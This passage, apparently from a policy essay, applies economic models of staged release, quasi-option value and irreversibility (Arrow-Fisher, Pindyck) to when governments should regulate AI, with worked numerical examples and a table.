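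Guerreiro and colleagues find that a simpler policy works better. If the regulator is confident enough that the benefits exceed the harm, it allows a full release at once. Otherwise it limits the product to a set number of users, studies the results, and then approves or withdraws it. The regulator needs only its own estimate of the danger, so the developer's private beliefs no longer matter.

A small test can be useful. In the model, the chance of learning something from *m* users is (*m*/*k*)^*α*, where *k* is the number of users that would make learning certain and *α* is less than 1. If *k* is a million and *α* is one half, the chance is 10% with 10,000 users and 50% with 250,000. Harm grows in proportion to the number of users, while the chance of learning rises quickly at first and then more slowly.

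Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented this work, many people found it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. They now cite Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April 2026 as an example. Britain's financial regulator adopted the same method in 2015, when it began letting firms try new products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since copied it.

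The policy is less useful if a release is permanent. In that case Guerreiro and colleagues would have the regulator decide once, allowing the product if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm and forbidding it otherwise. An official considering a model that anyone will be able to download faces a similar choice. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that harm depends on the number of users, which fits fraud and misinformation but not an AI that escapes during a test with no users.

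All three models assume that a government can tax a technology, restrict its use or withdraw it from the first day, and that officials understand the evidence. Europe needed more than five years to get comparable powers over general-purpose AI models. A legislator who finds any of the three models persuasive therefore has a reason to build a competent regulator early. This holds even for a legislator who agrees with Gans that the public should get most AI products quickly, because faster adoption is safe only if someone notices the harm and can act on it.

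### Irreversible laws and irreversible harm

The theory behind these models is more than fifty years old. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a wilderness area when the development is irreversible and people will later learn more about the land's value in its natural state.

Suppose development is worth $10 million, and the untouched land will turn out to be worth either $2 million or $16 million, with equal probability. The untouched land is worth $9 million on average, so a planner who has to decide today should develop it. A planner who can wait will develop it only if it turns out to be worth $2 million. Ignoring the cost of delay, waiting is worth the average of $10 million and $16 million, or $13 million. Waiting therefore gains the planner $3 million on average, even if the planner is not averse to risk.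 Economists call this gain quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment.

Both sides of the AI dispute can use this argument. AEI's *The Value of Waiting* applies it to AI bills. A regulator that waits can still act when it knows more, so any assessment of a new rule has to account for the flexibility lost by adopting it. Supporters of early action can reply that an AI company resembles the developer with the bulldozer, and that the government should stop it until people know what they would lose. The theory favours postponing whatever can't be undone, and with AI both the law and the harm may be hard to undo.

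Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, analysed both kinds of irreversibility together. A pollution rule makes companies spend money they can't get back, such as on new equipment, which favours waiting. Pollution that stays in the air or water for decades favours acting. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects, so it can recommend a rule too early or too late.

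*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example in which the losses and gains from acting now are nearly equal. A policy has an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion and an expected benefit of $2.5 billion, so an ordinary analysis would recommend adopting it at once. But in ten years the government will know whether each ton of pollution does $10 or $30 of damage a year, and at $10 the policy would not be worth its cost. Acting now gives up $1.33 billion, mostly the value of the chance to avoid that mistake, and gains $1.243 billion by preventing pollution sooner, so waiting is slightly better.

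| Change to the example | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wait ten years | $87 million |
| Pollution clears half as fast | Act now | $162 million |
| Repeal would recover 90% of the cost | Act now | $98 million |
| Damage per ton turns out to be $0 or $40 | Wait ten years | $506 million |

The third row supports the distinction between building capacity and restricting companies. If the example's other numbers stay the same, acting now becomes the better choice once repeal would recover about three quarters of the cost. A government could come close to recovering that share by closing a testing body, but not by repealing a licensing system.

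As the last row shows, more uncertainty doesn't always call for more caution. Widening the range of possible damage while keeping the average the same makes waiting more attractive. Pindyck calls this the "good news principle". A government that waits benefits when the news is good, because it avoids paying for a policy it didn't need, while if the news is bad, it would have wanted the policy anyway.

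This result gives some support to opponents of early AI rules, but it assumes the average damage is fixed, and people who fear AGI usually believe that the worst outcomes raise the average a great deal. The result also depends on the kind of uncertainty. Saphores and Carr studied uncertainty about the pollution itself and found that society should cut emissions immediately when that uncertainty is large enough. Anyone who cites "option value" to argue for or against an AI bill therefore needs to specify what is uncertain and what is irreversible.

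The pollution Pindyck analyzes builds up gradually, so a government that waits ten years can still prevent most of the later damage. An AGI that escaped human control might cause most of its damage soon after it arrived, and a policy adopted afterwards could be worthless. That makes the harm harder to reverse than in any row of the table.

Pindyck also assumes that information reaches the government without any effort. In practice, officials have to look for evidence of what AI can do, and the most useful evidence is inside the companies. If they can't test models or read incident reports, they may know little more after five years of waiting than they do now. They would have accepted the risks of delay and gained little of the option value that was supposed to justify it. This is the best economic argument for Winter and Bullock's radical optionality.

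Preparation can also make waiting safer by shortening the lead time. Suppose a government needs seven years to get a broad law working competently. Waiting five years to start then raises the chance that AGI arrives first by about 11 points on the panel's curve and about 18 on Ord's. But suppose the government spends those five years training testers, collecting reports and drafting the bill, so that only three years of work remain. The law is then ready in eight years instead of twelve, and the wait adds only about 2 points on the panel's curve and 5 on Ord's.

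California passed SB 53 quickly after the veto of SB 1047, which suggests that preparation can save time, but nobody has measured how much it saves on a broad restrictive law. If it saved only one year, waiting would still add about 8 points on the panel's curve and 15 on Ord's.
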